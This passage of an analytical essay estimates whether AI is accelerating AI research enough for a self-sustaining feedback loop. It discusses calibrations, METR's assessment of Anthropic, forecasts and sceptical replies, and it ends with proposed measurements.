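Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four, but the cause was the arrival of reasoning models.

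### When staff and chips keep growing

AI companies have not stopped hiring or buying chips, so what we observe is a feedback loop with outside help. Let g_X be the growth of research input from staff and experimental compute, g_T the growth of training compute, and φ the percentage by which research input rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Research input then grows at g_X plus φ times the growth of effective compute. Under balanced growth, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as research input, so effective compute grows at

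$$g_{\text{effective compute}} = \frac{r\,g_X + g_T}{1 - r\varphi}$$

The product rφ measures the strength of the loop, and progress sustains its own acceleration only if rφ exceeds 1. Without AI help, φ is zero and the denominator, 1 − rφ, is 1. If rφ is 0.5, the denominator halves, so the loop doubles the pace of progress for as long as staff and chips keep growing. If they stopped growing, the loop would die away.

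Progress takes time to reach its new pace. Suppose r is 1, λ is 0.7, and each year staff and experimental compute triple while training compute grows 4.5-fold. If a loop of strength 0.5 starts operating, progress is 1.4 times as fast after one year and 1.8 times as fast after two. With a loop of strength 0.65, it is 1.7 times as fast within the first year. So a loop well below the threshold can produce a rapid speed-up. The speed-up could also come from researchers learning to use AI they already had, which raises research input once.

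### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the loop. If, as before, r is 1 and each log point of efficiency adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the loop sustains itself when each index point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

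For the actual gain, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The newer model scores 16 points more. Studies had not established that AI sped up engineers at all in early 2025, while Anthropic staff surveyed for the launch of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 reported a fourfold gain. This gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

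or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. By the formula above, such a loop would still make progress 2.3 times as fast in the long run.

The fourfold figure is the weakest input. Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. In a METR (2026) survey, technical workers reported median gains of 1.4- to 2-fold in the value of their work and threefold in its speed. Speed gains tend to be larger because people use AI for some tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The calculation also combines a survey published alongside one model with the index score of another.

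Labour is also only part of research input. If it accounts for half, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research input.

Other errors would make the loop look too weak. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the most recent points probably added more than the first. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive after ten of those points and four times as productive after all 16. Each of the last six points would then have added 16%, which is above the threshold. The authors think the gain per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

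The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Observed gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Labour is half of research | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year (r = 0.83) | 18% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Software improves tenfold a year (r = 2.1) | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
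| Most of the gain came in the last six points | 15% | 16% | 1.06 |

Assuming that software progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold reverses the conclusion, and so does assuming that most of the gain was recent. The calibration shows which quantities matter, but it can't establish whether AI companies are above or below the threshold.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of an AI company so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

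Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Overall, METR estimates that the pace doubled, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

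The result depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump in ability at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress before or after it, could explain the scores of the public models alone. He thinks the scores of internal models rule out that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

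These findings provide little direct evidence about r. METR measured the speed of progress on well-specified tasks, but estimating r also requires the growth of research input and of algorithmic efficiency. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

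One of METR's public conclusions is more relevant to r. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks behind this conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says the conclusion covers the next year and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Both paths in the first table could show no strong diminishing returns over one year, since the company with an r of 0.8 slows only gradually.

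The formula for a growing company can roughly convert METR's speed estimate into a loop strength. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If progress stayed at that pace, the loop's strength would be 1 − 1/1.7, or 0.41. Attributing the whole increase to AI and using METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 gives 0.23 to 0.67. All of these values are below 1, but they are too low if the loop has only recently become strong and the pace is still rising.

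Anthropic's warning threshold is also about speed. The company defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because AI is automating research (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed that line. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company could meet the speed condition with an r of either 0.8 or 1.3, so meeting it does not show whether r is above 1.

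### How much research labour a doubling implies

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to how much help researchers must be getting. Effective compute depends on both training compute and software. If each used to supply half of its growth and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. She allows for software improving two to three times as fast. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in speed, or four- to ninefold.

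Even that is not enough once the faster pace has lasted for a while, because researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. Cotra estimates that a gain of about tenfold is needed today, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

The twelvefold figure can be used to update the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. Going from a fourfold to a twelvefold gain is a further tripling, which amounts to more than 15% per index point if the models used in the autumn score less than about seven points above the earlier ones. In that case, the loop would recently have crossed the calibration's threshold. However, both figures are self-reported, and neither accounts for the need for experimental compute.

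A speed-up of this size counts against the strictest views about compute. If ρ, the exponent in the CES function, were −1 and labour and compute had equal weights, no amount of labour could make software progress more than twice as fast. But milder bottlenecks fit the data about as well as no bottleneck. With twelve times the labour, software progress is 3.5 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 2.6 times as fast if it is −0.4. Cotra's range is too wide to distinguish these two values, but the difference affects whether progress would accelerate. At that level of labour, another 1% of labour adds 0.5% to research input if ρ is 0 and 0.27% if it is −0.4. With chips fixed, r would therefore have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate if ρ is 0, and 3.7 if it is −0.4.

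Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a similar conclusion by splitting the loop into stages. He now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. His view on whether labour can substitute for compute has changed only a little, since shortages could still slow progress later and many improvements may depend on larger training runs. He also notes that some recent progress came from unusually productive research, as with reinforcement learning, which suggests somewhat higher returns. The more of the speed-up one attributes to AI labour, the weaker this evidence becomes. Overall, he now thinks it much more likely that AI research will be automated soon, and moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

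### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, responded more strongly. In its model, AI that can write code lets a company run more experiments, and AI with better "research taste" gets more progress out of each one. But returns diminish, because each software improvement makes the next one harder to find. With fixed compute, progress accelerates if AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. This is the r = 1 condition applied to the quality of AI researchers instead of their number.

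The model also needs a starting point for automation. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, set it by the effective compute a fully automated coder would require. Their preferred method extrapolates the current productivity gain from AI coding tools until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also interprets METR's assessment as implying that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, even under their most aggressive assumptions. They kept the model's equations and parameter ranges and selected the simulated runs that matched the new figure. In those runs, the median date for an AI researcher good enough to replace a company's whole human research staff was February 2027.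 Requiring the runs also to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave later dates, because this implied slower growth than in the typical selected run.

This filtering is a sensible way to use a new observation, but it reveals little about r. A run can match a 1.7-fold speed-up because ideas remain easy to find or because AI has already taken over much of the work. The selected runs also come from the edge of what the modellers had thought likely, where the results depend heavily on the joint distribution they used to sample the parameters. They say the model's parameters or structure may have been wrong, but they could not reach strong conclusions about which.

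Their forecast of when AI will replace human researchers does not depend on self-sustaining acceleration, so r matters more for what happens afterwards. A straight-line extrapolation of the recent pace, with no further speed-up from automation, also gives a date before the end of 2027. Other simple methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One of them extrapolates the rise in the productivity gain per index point, which Cunningham and colleagues estimated at 9%, and gives July or December 2027 depending on how much automation there was a year ago. All the forecast's authors now expect AI that can replace human researchers in 2027 if companies don't deliberately slow down.

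### Naam's sceptical case

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the model of Cunningham and colleagues to argue the opposite. He estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, much lower than the 0.56 in the original calibration. Experimental compute could account for the difference. If labour makes up a third of research, the loop is 5.3 times too weak with a fourfold gain in staff productivity and 10.7 times too weak with a twofold gain.

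Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that large reported gains in AI use bring much smaller gains in results, and that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. In September, he argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration and that better AI might be necessary just to keep up the existing pace.

METR's assessment, published about six weeks later, is the best answer to the claim about acceleration. Naam's loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast in the long run, whereas METR's figures imply that AI has made it 1.7 times as fast. Naam's estimate is easier to defend using the figure for all developers, which is 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the speed-up from AI is 1.3 and the loop strength is 0.24, just above the top of his range. His case also holds if much of the speed-up came from a single round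 of adopting AI agents.

Cotra agrees with Naam that AI must keep improving to sustain a faster pace of progress. Under the law of motion, software progress can stay three times as fast only if research input also grows three times as fast, whatever the value of r. Naam takes this as a reason to expect progress to stall. Cotra thinks AI's contribution may well grow quickly enough, because each improvement makes researchers faster. They disagree about the strength of this feedback loop, which neither can measure from public data.

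Another reply comes from Patel (2026), who compares AI research with mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. AI has solved many well-defined mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields. Patel argues that this ability should matter even more in AI research, where companies care whether a method works and have little need for new theory. He cites a researcher's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier from ideas already available. This is good evidence that AI can find many more improvements. It is weaker evidence about r, because a large stock of overlooked ideas could produce a burst of progress that ends when AI has used them up.

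### Measurements that would narrow r

Growth in algorithmic efficiency is the most valuable thing to measure, since Tadepalli found that it accounts for more of the uncertainty about an explosion than any other input. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish training compute for models since 2024 and to estimate efficiency at several training scales. They cite Gundlach's team, which estimated pretraining progress at 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If research input triples every year, r is 0.37 at the small-run rate and 0.83 at the frontier rate. Measurements at today's scale with compute held fixed would show which rate is closer to the one possible during an explosion.

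Estimating the denominator would require companies to publish what they spend on researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI agents, and how the price of each changes. In the earlier worked example, replacing headcount with a spending-weighted average lowered r from 1.28 to 0.98. Knowing the share spent on running agents would also help in estimating how strongly research input responds to better AI.

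A randomised trial could measure that response directly by giving some researchers a newer model than others. The models should be several index points apart, because over a single point a productivity gain of 15% would be almost impossible to distinguish from one of 9%. Over five points, a gain of 15% per point makes researchers 2.1 times as productive and a gain of 9% makes them 1.6 times as productive, a difference that a moderately large trial could detect. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would show whether the gain per point is rising.

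Trials that vary researchers and compute separately would show how much r falls when chips are fixed. They also need a group that gets more of both, because the competing models differ most clearly in that case. With equal weights and ρ = 0, ten times the labour or ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as productive, and multiplying the two effects gives the tenfold gain from having both. If ρ is −0.4, each alone gives a 2.4-fold gain, and multiplying them predicts only a sixfold gain, although having both still gives tenfold. If the trials use AI agents in place of people, the results might not carry over to human teams.

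Besides random compute budgets, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments on where software progress comes from. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data to separate the contribution of each. If data explains most of the gain, estimates of research input have to include spending on data, and future progress depends on whether AI can produce more data. Ho and Whitfill also want to test whether methods discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, researchers need less compute for experiments, and the correction for fixed chips is smaller. They caution that testing this at the frontier takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

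None of these trials measures how fast ideas get harder to find. To test this, a company could hold the team of AI agents and their compute fixed and measure how long each successive doubling of a small model's efficiency takes. Each doubling should take 2^β times as long as the one before. If λ is 0.7, that factor is 1.83 when r is 0.8 and 1.45 when r is 1.3. The agents might run out of improvements within their reach, which would make β look too high, so the company would have to repeat the test with stronger agents. Trammell's proposal to vary the number of agents would measure λ, and the two results together would give an estimate of r that does not rely on balanced growth.

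| Measurement | Estimate it would change |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Efficiency at several training scales | The part of that growth that continues when compute is fixed |
| Spending shares and prices | Growth of research input, and the weight of AI agents in it |
| Trials of older and newer models | Gain in research per index point |
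| Trials varying researchers and compute | Labour's share of research (α) and how well labour replaces compute (ρ) |
| Old and new algorithms on old and new data | Whether data belongs in research input |
| A fixed team of agents over successive doublings | How fast ideas get harder to find (β) |
| Different numbers of agents on the same task | The effect of duplicated work (λ) |

Companies already hold much of the data in the first three rows, and could publish growth rates without revealing the methods behind them. The trials would cost more, but most could start with small models. Small-model results would be least reliable for estimating the correction for fixed chips, because that correction depends on how much researchers can learn without experiments on models near the frontier.
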